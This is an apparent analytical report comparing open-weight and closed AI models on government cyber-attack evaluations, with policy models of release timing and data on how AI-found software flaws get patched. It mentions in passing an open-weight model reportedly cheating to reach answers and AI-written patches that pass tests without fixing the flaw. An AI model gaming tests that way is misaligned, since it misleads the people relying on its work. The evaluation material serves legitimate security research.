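The simulated network had no active defenders or security software, and the models were not penalized for setting off alerts. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the models would perform against well-defended companies. The measured lag is less affected because every model had the same advantage, but closed models might lead by more against active defenders. AISI also could not tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not follow a long plan. It made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

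### Results since July

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot published its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached, on average, step 17 of the attack in The Last Ones, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten runs, while the strongest closed models had done so six or seven times.

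GLM-5.3 followed in August, and CAISI put it about four months behind the best American models. The newest measurement is from 8 December. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro is the first open-weight model to reach Mythos 5's level on a new set of simulated networks. AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards for the comparison. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes the first network as better protected than many earlier test targets, with antivirus software on every machine and weaker login methods disabled.

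*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro completed the attack on that network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models, because three successes are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. The tests again had no human defenders.

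The table counts every lag from release to release, so Epoch's entry differs from its published figure.

| Test | Open-weight model | Closed models at about the same level | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex (February) | 4 |
| AISI, narrow tasks | V4-Pro (April) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 |
| AISI, The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 (June) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Almost 7 |
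| AISI, The Last Ones | V4-Pro (April) | Below Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | More than 7 |
| CAISI, combined cyber score | GLM-5.2 (June) | Opus 4.6 (February) | 4 |
| Mantell and Stewart, Epoch's cyber index | GLM-5.3 (August) | Between GPT-5.4 (March) and GPT-5.5 (April) | 4 to 5 |
| AISI, new networks | K3.1 Pro (October, weights in November) | Mythos 5 (June) | 4 to 5 |

In July, AISI warned that its results did not show whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring. K3.1 Pro's results suggest that open-weight models have now done so, and AISI says the gap "has broadly held". Closed models have also improved. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had already completed AISI's hardest network, which neither K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could complete. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to reach the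 level of today's best closed models in 2027.

It is unclear whether the lag in cyber security differs from the general lag. CAISI found GLM-5.2 four months behind in cyber security but six months behind overall. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average general lag of four months since January 2026 and a cyber lag of six to seven months, but most of that difference could come from counting the cyber figure from October.

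### Why the answer depends on the task

How far GLM-5.3 trails Mythos 5 depends heavily on the test. In Z.ai's own figures, as reported by eWeek, GLM-5.3 was level with Mythos 5 on one benchmark and far behind on two others.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Trigger a known flaw | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | Build a powerful exploit from a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 54.4% | 78.0% |
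| ExploitGym, six-hour limit | Complete attack-development tasks | 130 tasks | 247 tasks |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.6% on CyberGym, so three models were within a percentage point of each other. The benchmark may have become too easy to separate the best models. It is also a poor measure of how well a model finds new flaws, because the model receives a description of the flaw it has to trigger. noze points out that when CyberGym's creators looked for unknown flaws, people checked 759 crashes and confirmed only nine new flaws.

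ExploitBench is harder. It uses 41 real flaws and awards credit for 16 milestones, from reproducing a crash to running the attacker's own code, so its scores don't measure the share of flaws fully exploited. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, and Kimi K3 scored 32% without a single full exploit. The best American models ran their own code on 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives their average score as 76.2%.

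Anthropic's results for GLM-5.3 look more alarming than Z.ai's, but the two are compatible because Anthropic compared it with Mythos Preview, from April, and Z.ai compared it with the stronger Mythos model from June. Fasano and colleagues counted 50 working browser exploits in 410 attempts by GLM-5.3, against 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference small enough to be chance. In July, CAISI scored Mythos Preview at 57.2% on ExploitBench, close to Z.ai's figure for GLM-5.3. Comparisons across reports are rough because the set-up affects the score. GLM-5.2, for example, got 21% in one CAISI report and 24% in another two weeks later.

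Open-weight models seem to trail closed ones by more on long attacks than on short tasks. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, gave 13 scenarios to GLM-5.3, each requiring it to plan and carry out an attack in several stages. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the model completed three of them at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. Closed models had begun to make this kind of progress eight months earlier, with GPT-5.2. The lag may be shorter than eight months, because GLM-5.3 may be better than GPT-5.2 was.

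Memorized code can also distort the comparison. When Irregular hid flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them, the model often recalled the original code and could identify what had changed. Recalled code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. An attacker looking for flaws in software unfamiliar to the model would not get this help. Irregular saw closed models do the same, so it isn't clear which group benefits more.

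CAISI's software engineering tests suggest that public benchmarks can make open-weight models look closer to closed ones than they are. On a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.0%. On a private set that developers could not have trained on, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%. The two sets test different programming skills, so familiarity with the public problems may explain only part of why the gap is wider on the private set.

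### What the same work costs

An open-weight model released months after a comparable closed model may still cost less to use for the same work. AISI used developers' advertised prices to compare the costs of paired models on tasks that both solved every time. It also estimated the cost of a run of The Last Ones that used the full 100 million tokens allowed.

| Closed and open-weight model | Cost per solved task | Cost of a full attack run |
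|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $15.17 and $6.12 | $85 and $46 |
| Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro | $12.50 and $0.28 | $85 and $1.19 |

Opus 4.6 cost about two and a half times as much per task as GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost about 45 times as much as V4-Pro. Axios reported that GLM-5.2 cost roughly half as much to run as Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5.

These figures cover only tasks that both models could do reliably. On harder tasks, the cost per success is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. If a $46 attempt works one time in ten and an $85 attempt works seven times in ten, the cheaper model costs $460 per success and the more expensive one about $121. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, but the extra attempts wouldn't help if V4-Pro could never get past a certain step.

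K3.1 Pro's attacks are cheap, even though they can fail. Martin reports that each successful one cost about $42 in AISI's December test, but AISI gave no cost for Mythos 5.

The prices also apply only when someone else runs the model. AISI did not buy access from the open-weight developers themselves, so its real costs may have differed. An attacker who wants privacy has to rent or buy suitable hardware. Models that can run on an ordinary graphics card trail further behind. Epoch estimated in August 2025 that such models matched the general ability of the best AI within a year, but the estimate did not cover hacking.

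### Why open-weight developers catch up quickly

A developer can make a model much better at hacking by training its existing base model further on particular tasks, without repeating the slow and expensive process of training a base model on an enormous amount of text. GLM-5.3 came out two months after GLM-5.2 and has the same base. Z.ai attributes all the improvement to further training, mostly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success.

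Hacking suits this method because a computer can check whether the target program crashed or the attacker's code ran, so the model can practise many times without a person marking its work. An independent test supports Z.ai's claim of a large gain. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report, says Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code.

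Moonshot took the same route from K3 to K3.1 Pro in three months, but it cut hacking data before releasing the weights, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The aim was to reduce the model's ability to write working exploits (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The model still matched Mythos 5 in AISI's simulated networks. Perhaps those attacks depended more on planning and on using known weaknesses than on writing difficult exploits. If so, the cuts could have worked as intended and still left the model able to carry out attacks.

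Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, is another shortcut. The developer gets examples of skilled work without working out how to train a model to do it. The technique is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

On 8 September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*, 2026). In talks in July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. Reuters cites an unnamed US official who said Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several (*China taps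 US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*, 2026).

The cyber results fit the second view better. The Decoder, a technology news site, suggested in July that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 was so far behind on exploits. A distilled model can learn only from the answers its developer manages to collect, and closed providers block many requests for exploits. If that explanation is right, distillation alone should leave open-weight models weak at this skill. But GLM-5.3 became much better at it within weeks. Z.ai attributes the improvement to practice, though the company's account doesn't rule out that it also trained on closed models' answers. If practice was enough, stopping distillation would lengthen the lag by less than the US official's explanation implies, because rivals banned from copying a closed model could still build their own exercises.

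## Whom withholding a model delays

Withholding a model delays only people who have no adequate substitute. When an open-weight model catches up with the closed one, the delay ends for everyone who can run the open-weight model. Some attackers can get a substitute sooner by other routes, and some defenders have to wait longer.

Saxe (2026) argues against restriction in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*. Attackers already have capable open-weight models, and Saxe doubts that they will rely much on closed ones. Saxe also thinks skilled attackers have less to gain from AI, because they can already break into any organisation they choose. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that policies aimed only at restricting open weights may make misuse harder to see without reducing the risk in proportion. These arguments depend on how fast each group finds a substitute,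 how many attackers would never find one, and what each group does with the capability.

### An earlier debate about publishing research

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether publishing AI research helps attackers or defenders more. A publication adds little for an attacker who can't understand or apply it, or who would have obtained the knowledge anyway (which they call "counterfactual possession"). The people who gain most are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it themselves, a range of ability the paper calls the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in this zone depends on what a developer publishes. Weights, for instance, are especially useful to people who could not afford to train the model.

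The same two factors apply to defenders, but publication helps them only if an effective defence exists, enough people work on it, and it can spread at a reasonable cost. Shevlane and Dafoe thought that disclosing software flaws often meets these conditions, because programmers can usually write a patch within weeks and many computers install it automatically. They were more doubtful about AI research, because much of the misuse they considered, such as faking a chief executive's voice by phone, exploits social habits that nobody can patch. An AI model that finds software flaws seems closer to the case of disclosing them, as long as maintainers can fix the flaws as fast as they are found.

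They also warned against judging a publication by its effect on the most capable attackers. A state agency might not need the publication, but many other attackers have less talent and computing power. The same objection could be raised against Saxe's point about skilled attackers.

### Commey's four policies and three groups

Commey turned some of these factors into a mathematical model. A developer already has a dual-use AI model and chooses one of four policies:

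- **Controlled access:** the developer keeps the weights and offers hosted or vetted use.
- **Defender-first window:** chosen defenders get the model immediately, and the developer publishes the weights after a period τ.
- **Safeguarded open weights:** the developer publishes the weights immediately, with default safeguards such as refusal training.
- **Minimally restricted open weights:** the developer publishes them immediately with few safeguards.

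Three groups respond: well-resourced attackers (S), opportunistic attackers (O) and defenders (D). The defenders include many separate maintainers and organisations that cover different software, so they add protection that one large team would not. Commey assumes that well-resourced attackers can remove the default safeguards from published weights, but that these safeguards still deter some opportunists and hinder defenders a little.

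Each policy's welfare score is its benefits minus its harms, with later years counting for less. The benefits include privacy, competition and independence from a provider, so a policy can score well for reasons unrelated to stopping attacks.

### How much capability release adds

Commey assumes that if the developer withholds the model, group *i* finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate of λ_i per year, so its average wait is 1/λ_i years. If we split *t* years into a large number *n* of short intervals, the group has a chance of about λ_i·t/n of finding a substitute in each one. Its chance of still waiting after *t* years is therefore about (1 − λ_i·t/n)^n, which approaches exp(−λ_i·t) as *n* grows.

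If the developer publishes the model instead, the group certainly has it. Release therefore raises the group's chance of having the capability by exp(−λ_i·t), the chance that it would otherwise still have been waiting. Multiplying by q_i, the usefulness of the model to that group, gives

capability that release adds for group *i* by time *t* = q_i · exp(−λ_i · t).

In the baseline, well-resourced attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.95 a year and defenders at 0.70, so attackers wait about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43. The table shows what release adds after one year in this case and three variations.

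| Case | λ_S | λ_D | q_S | q_D | Added for well-resourced attackers | Added for defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline rates, equal usefulness | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Baseline rates and usefulness | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.10 | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Defenders find substitutes faster | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| Model much more useful for attack | 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

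When a model is equally useful to attackers and defenders, releasing it always adds more for the group that is slower to find a substitute. In the first row, defenders are slower, which supports Saxe. In the third row, release adds more for attackers, because most defenders would have had a substitute within a year anyway and most attackers would not. In the last row, attackers find substitutes much faster than defenders, but release still adds more for attackers because the model is five times as useful for attack as for defense.

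The result also depends on the date chosen. With the baseline usefulness in the second row, release helps attackers more for roughly the first seven months and defenders more after that. By then, a better model may have replaced the published one.

The formula covers how much capability each group gains, but not how the group uses it. In a July 2026 statement, Anthropic disputed that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. Its example was biology, where an attacker might quickly produce a virus that would take years to defend against. The example is weaker evidence about software, because people can usually repair software much faster.

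### Opportunistic attackers and irreversible loss

Opportunistic attackers rarely find a substitute when a developer withholds a model, so their λ is close to zero. Releasing the model therefore gives them nearly its full usefulness over any period. This is the strongest reason to withhold a model that well-resourced attackers can easily replace.

A small amount of opportunistic misuse can make release harmful on balance. Suppose a unit of capability does as much good when defenders have it as it does harm when well-resourced attackers have it. In the table's first row, release then adds 0.50 of protection and 0.39 of harm, so protection exceeds harm by 0.11. Release at that date does more harm than good if opportunists gain one full unit of capability and do more than 11% as much harm with it as well-resourced attackers would.

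Commey also subtracts a one-time penalty for losses that persist because nobody can recall published weights. In the baseline this penalty is 0.38 for safeguarded open weights, 0.52 for minimally restricted ones and zero for controlled access. Setting it to zero favours controlled access, since a hosted system can also cause lasting losses, for example if someone breaks into the provider. Commey therefore varies the controlled-access figure in other calculations.

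If a hostile state already has an equally good model, withholding one doesn't change that state's capability and may deprive defenders of a useful tool. Withholding can still prevent opportunistic misuse and irreversible loss, but Commey would consider it justified in that case only if the harm prevented exceeds the benefit that defenders and other users lose.

All else equal, the faster attackers switch to substitutes, the better open release looks compared with controlled access. In a simplified version of the calculation, there is at most one threshold rate of switching above which open release is better. Open release may not be better at any rate if opportunistic misuse is severe enough, and it may be better at every rate if its other benefits are large enough.

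### Whether a head start protects anyone

A defender-first window gives chosen defenders the model before attackers get it, but it protects those defenders only once they have used the model to secure their systems. For the head start to work, they must finish before well-resourced attackers find a substitute and before the developer publishes the weights.

Let μ be the yearly rate at which a chosen defender finishes. The chance that it finishes in a short interval *du* around time *u* is μ·exp(−μu)·du, and the chance that attackers still have no substitute at that time is exp(−λ_S·u). Multiplying these and adding up the results from the start of the window to its end at τ gives

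chance that the head start works = μ/(μ + λ_S) · (1 − exp(−(μ + λ_S)τ)).

The fraction μ/(μ + λ_S) is the chance that the defender finishes before the attackers if the window never closes. The rest of the formula is the chance that either side finishes before the window closes.

In the baseline, μ is 2.5, so a chosen defender needs about five months on average. With a half-year window, the defender finishes first about 60% of the time, attackers find a substitute first about 23% of the time, and neither has finished when the weights come out about 18% of the time. The table compares this with Commey's example of slow defenders and fast attackers.

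| Length of window | Baseline (μ = 2.5, λ_S = 0.95) | Slow defenders, fast attackers (μ = 0.5, λ_S = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 9% | 2% |
| Half a year | 60% | 10% |
| One year | 70% | 11% |
| No limit | 72% | 11% |

Each extension of the window helps less than the last. In the baseline, doubling it from six months to a year adds only about ten percentage points to the chance of success. In the right-hand column, even an unlimited window would fail eight times out of nine, so the only useful change would be to speed up the defenders or slow down the attackers.

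Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks. The 9% figure illustrates how little a short delay achieves if repairs usually take months. It is not an estimate for the GLM-5.3 release, because nobody knows the real rates and a well-prepared partner could finish some repairs within days.

The formula describes one typical defender. Commey accounts separately for the share of the world's software that the chosen group covers, and leaves out faulty repairs and leaks by its members. A 60% chance for each partner would protect an organisation outside the group only if that organisation depended on software that a partner had repaired.

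### Which policy comes out best

On the baseline figures, the defender-first window scores best at 1.72 years. Commey cautions against treating this as a recommendation, because the calculation allowed no window longer than two years and the result is close to that limit. Well-resourced attackers would also have about an 80% chance of finding a substitute before a window that long closed, so part of the window's value must come from delaying opportunistic misuse and irreversible loss.

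Commey then repeated the comparison for 2,048 combinations of values for 13 inputs, including substitution rates, opportunistic misuse, deployment speed and the benefits of openness.

| Policy | Welfare score in the baseline (higher is better) | Share of points where it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Defender-first window | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
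| Minimally restricted open weights | −1.955 | 6.8% |

Commey chose the range for each input to illustrate the arguments and did not estimate it from data, so these shares, including the 43.6% for safeguarded open weights, are not probabilities that a policy is best. Controlled access is best at 7.7% of points with narrower ranges and at 32.3% with wider ones. Safeguarded open weights lead in every version, but with the widest ranges they are best at only 33.4% of points, barely ahead of controlled access.

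The ranges may also favour release. In the main version, attackers find substitutes between 0.3 and 3 times as fast as defenders. If the points are spread evenly over that range, attackers are faster in about three-quarters of them, but whether attackers are actually faster is one of the main disagreements.

Controlled access is best at 25.3% of points in the quarter of the range where attackers find substitutes most slowly, and at 12.9% in the quarter where they find them fastest. That share rises from 2.5% where opportunistic misuse is lowest to 38.2% where it is highest. So the harm done by attackers who have no substitute affects the ranking more than how quickly other attackers find one. The share also falls from 31.5% to 6.5% as the wider benefits of openness increase.

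The defender-first window is best at 642 points, but at 118 of them it leads by less than 0.01, which is negligible on this scale. In the baseline, immediate safeguarded release does better only if defenders start using the published weights sooner than well-resourced attackers do.

A developer's choice of release policy is poor evidence of which policy is best for everyone. Commey points out that controlled access brings in subscription revenue whether or not it delays attackers, so a company may restrict access too much. A company can also release too freely if publication makes its model an industry standard while other people suffer the harm from misuse.

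### What nobody has measured

Commey lists six quantities that a real decision would require and that remain unmeasured:

- how long well-resourced attackers need to find an adequate substitute by any route;
- how long different kinds of defenders need to obtain one they can legally use, and what it costs them;
- how long defenders take to turn access into working protection;
- how many attackers only a public release would enable, and how much harm they would do;
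- how much extra protection comes from wider participation, and how cheaply each side turns capability into attack or defence;
- how often providers block legitimate security work, how long an exception takes, and whether sensitive data can stay with the defender.

The measured lag of open-weight models, four to seven months in most tests, doesn't answer the first question, because it is the time between two product releases, while λ describes how soon a particular group can use a substitute. A state agency that steals a closed model's weights doesn't need to wait for an open-weight model. A small criminal group without the hardware to run one may have to wait until long after its publication.

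The lag also differs from task to task, so one group can have a different λ for each.

Above all, the lag is the same for everyone, so it can't show whether attackers find substitutes faster than defenders. If the first adequate substitute is a new open-weight model from another developer, both groups can download it on the same day. Commey assumes that the groups find substitutes independently and acknowledges that this rules out such shared events. In cyber security, these releases may be the most common source of substitutes. Attackers would then have an advantage only if they could steal or buy access earlier, or put the new model to use faster.

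Treating the lag as the attackers' average wait anyway would raise λ_S from the baseline 0.95 a year to between about 1.7 and 3. With the same defenders, the chance that a half-year head start works would fall from 60% to between 43% and 52%.

### Rival models of release timing

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) also studies how long a head start a developer should give defenders. It uses a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a decision and the others respond to it. The developer chooses how long the defender will have a new AI model before the attacker does. The defender and attacker then race over the same software flaws in one-week rounds.

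The attacker has to find a flaw and write an exploit. The defender has to find the flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait for users to install it. At each step, the attacker or defender has a fixed chance of success per week that depends on its AI model. If that chance is κ, the step takes 1/κ weeks on average. Adding up the steps with the paper's estimates for two Anthropic models gives the following average times for a single flaw.

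| AI model each side has | Attacker has a working exploit after | Defender ships a patch after |
|---|---|---|
| Both have Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Only the defender has Mythos Preview | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

When both sides get the better model, both become faster, but the attacker's lead grows from about one and a half weeks to three. When only the defender gets it, the defender finishes first. Landolt and colleagues therefore conclude that defenders benefit from being more capable than attackers, and hardly at all from an improvement that both share. These averages leave out a shortcut in the full game that lets an attacker work out a flaw by studying the released patch.

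For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the best head start in the game is 24 weeks if there are two flaws and 12 weeks if there is one. The 24-week head start makes attacks about a fifth less frequent than immediate public release does. Some head start was best in 80% to 95% of trials that varied the estimates of the models' skills, depending on which pair of successive models was compared.

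Those percentages, like Commey's shares, are not the probability that the policy is right. The weekly chances of success are estimates that GPT-5.1 made from benchmark results while playing five security experts. The developer's loss from delay is also an assumption rather than a measurement, and the best length of delay depends on it.

The larger problem is that the game assumes the attacker stays one generation behind until the head start ends. At Commey's baseline rate, well-resourced attackers would have about a 35% chance of finding a substitute during the 24-week head start. The measured lag of open-weight models is about as long, so one could close the gap before the head start ended. The game also has only one defender, so it doesn't account for defenders left out of the early release. Both simplifications make a head start look better than it would be in practice.

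Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that training a model to a given standard gets cheaper over the years as chips and training methods improve, so more developers can do it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. In Commey's terms, this suggests that λ rises over time. But the same improvements let the largest developers build still better models, so they tend to reach dangerous capabilities first. Pilz and colleagues suggest using that lead to build defences, for example by finding flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Withholding each new model for a limited time could then be useful even if every capability eventually spreads.

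A game-theory study of software offers some support for openness, but only by analogy. In *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (2026), well-meaning and malicious hackers choose which systems to examine, and open systems take less effort to examine than closed ones. In this game, a well-meaning hacker is always more likely to reach a system before a malicious one does if the system is open. But the open system is the target, whereas an open-weight model is mainly a tool that people use on other targets. The result could apply to flaws in the model itself, but it doesn't show who benefits more from using the model to hack something else.

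### When each developer points to the others

A substitute usually exists because another developer released it. Shevlane and Dafoe thought researchers should ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" rather than excuse a risky publication by saying that someone else would soon publish the same thing. Otherwise, several developers could each publish because they expected the others to, even though all would have preferred that nobody did. Commey's formulas don't capture this, because they treat other developers' releases as fixed.

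Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks compared their own risk with that of competitors' models. OpenAI's framework, for example, allowed it to weaken its safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI would do so only if the overall risk of severe harm did not rise meaningfully, and would keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

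Williams and colleagues doubt that a company can reliably check this condition, because it would have to judge the capabilities and safeguards of a model it did not build. They also warn that one company's decision could lead many others to weaken their safeguards at the same time. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* raises a similar concern about comparing each new model with the riskiest ones already available. It also finds that developers do not consistently state which comparison they use.

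A developer that ignored existing substitutes could block its own users without protecting anyone. Once a rival has published its weights, they stay available even if the developer withholds a similar model. But a rival release that the developer only expects may never happen, or may happen partly because the developer released its own model first.

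## Whether early access for defenders leads to fixed software

Early access protects people only if someone uses it to fix software and the fixes reach the machines running that software. This takes several steps in practice, and AI has sped up the first much more than the last. Commey's formula for a successful head start treats them as one step that takes about five months on average.

### From discovery to installation

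One flaw Mythos Preview found was in wolfSSL, an open-source encryption library used on billions of devices. It would have let an attacker forge security certificates and make a fake bank website look genuine. The finding was only a candidate at first, because a model can be wrong about what it has found.

Anthropic has hired outside security firms to try to reproduce suspected flaws and judge how serious they are. If a flaw is real and has no fix yet, the software's maintainers get a detailed report. By convention, the finder waits 90 days before publishing the details, or about 45 days from the release of a patch if that comes sooner. The maintainers then write a fix, test it and release a new version. wolfSSL's maintainers have done this, but a device that uses the library stays vulnerable until it receives the new version.

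| Step | What AI speeds up | What still limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Reading code and testing many suspicions at once | Mainly the cost of computing |
| Checking | Reproducing the fault and gathering evidence | People who can confirm that it is real and serious |
| Reporting | Drafting the report | Maintainers' time to read it |
| Repair | Drafting a patch | Someone who knows the code well enough to judge the patch |
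| Release | Running tests | Release schedules and the risk of breaking something |
| Installation | Very little so far | Device makers, companies and users |

Work on Firefox shows how much faster finding flaws has become. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in 2025. Mozilla then found 271 flaws with Mythos Preview and fixed them in a single version, Firefox 150.

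Mozilla has a security team that can handle so many reports, but many projects don't. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, argue that the scarce resource is now the people who review and release fixes. They divide the cost of a fix into finding candidates (*G*), checking them (*V*), preparing a repair (*R*) and the maintainers' own review and release work (*T*). If there are *N* candidates and a share *s* of them are real, then

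cost per accepted fix = (*G* + *V* + *R* + *T*) / (*N* · *s*).

In a hypothetical example, a model produces 1,000 candidate flaws for $100,000, and 600 of them are real. Checking takes three hours per candidate, and each real flaw then needs eight hours of repair and four hours of review, all at $100 an hour. Each fix costs about $1,870, most of it for human work, and free discovery would only reduce that to $1,700. The 1,000 candidates need 10,200 hours of human work, so ten times as many would need 102,000.

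AI can help write the patches, but it still makes mistakes that a specialist has to catch. Researchers at the password-manager company 1Password gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both with vetted access, six serious, complicated flaws to repair (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*). They counted a patch as successful if it closed every known way of exploiting the flaw and did not wrongly change how the program behaved. Both models had a low success rate, often closing only some of the vulnerable paths or writing a patch that passed the tests without removing the cause. Six difficult flaws are a small sample, and newer models may do better. Anthropic seems to share the concern about faulty patches, since a person has to approve every patch that Mythos suggests through Claude Security, according to TNW (2026).

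### What Project Glasswing has fixed

Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations Mythos early, is the largest test of whether early access leads to fixed software. In May 2026, about a month into the project, Anthropic reported that it and roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs a large share of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them high or critical.

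Outsiders can't tell how many of the partners' flaws are now fixed. As KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out, a company such as Microsoft or Cisco can find and patch a flaw in its own software without it ever appearing in Anthropic's public figures. Those figures cover only the open-source software that Anthropic scans itself. On 2 November, Anthropic (2026) gave these totals:

| Stage | Number of findings |
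|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without outside review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them, and fewer than 2% of all candidates.

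VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, gives a much lower number. In its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity counted only 217 fixed flaws and called the result "a staggering failure". *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) adds that maintainers had received reports of another 4,866 flaws, and that Anthropic had not yet reported 193 others.

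Both counts come from Anthropic. VulnCheck used the company's public ledger, which lists individual findings and marks 217 as fixed. According to KIberblick, these are among the 629 fixed flaws in Anthropic's larger count. That count includes every reported flaw for which the maintainers have released a fix, even if they never replied to the report. Anthropic also withholds a flaw's details from the ledger until the disclosure period ends, which may be why the ledger lags behind the larger count.

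The trend also depends on which count one uses. VulnCheck found only 15 more fixes in the ledger than in September. But in September, Garrity (2026) noted in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws. By that measure, maintainers patched 208 more in about two months. VulnCheck therefore seems to understate the repairs, though its main criticism still holds because Anthropic added nearly 12,000 candidates over the same period.

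Anthropic gave three reasons in May for the low number of patches. Many reports were still within the 90-day period, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and Mythos was adding work to "an already-overloaded security ecosystem". The first reason may still explain part of the November figure, because the ledger listed only about 2,300 reported flaws in early September. There is now more evidence for the third. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly, and in October Anthropic wrote in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it was still "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to check what its models found.

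Anthropic also said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. This probably understates the real time, because the average excludes flaws that maintainers had not yet patched.

### More reports, and more work for maintainers

In October Anthropic introduced OSS Scanner, which sends maintainers reports as soon as the model produces them, without a person checking them first. Skipping that check removes a delay at Anthropic but leaves maintainers to check the reports themselves. Projects have to opt in, and Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) recommends the service for those that already keep up with verified reports.

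Maintainers can have to sort through many reports that turn out not to be vulnerabilities, as happened with curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the first 34 he published, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were real but of low severity, and nine still awaited a decision. Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low and medium severity only as public posts, because it receives so many from all sources.

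This is compatible with Anthropic's figure of 94.2% correct findings, which measures something different. That figure covers only the findings that outside firms reviewed, about 17% of all candidates, whereas curl's reports seem to have come through the unreviewed route. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that Anthropic also counts a finding as correct if it is a duplicate or if the maintainer decides not to fix it. A maintainer gains little from either. In September, Garrity found 18 flaws in the ledger that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them.

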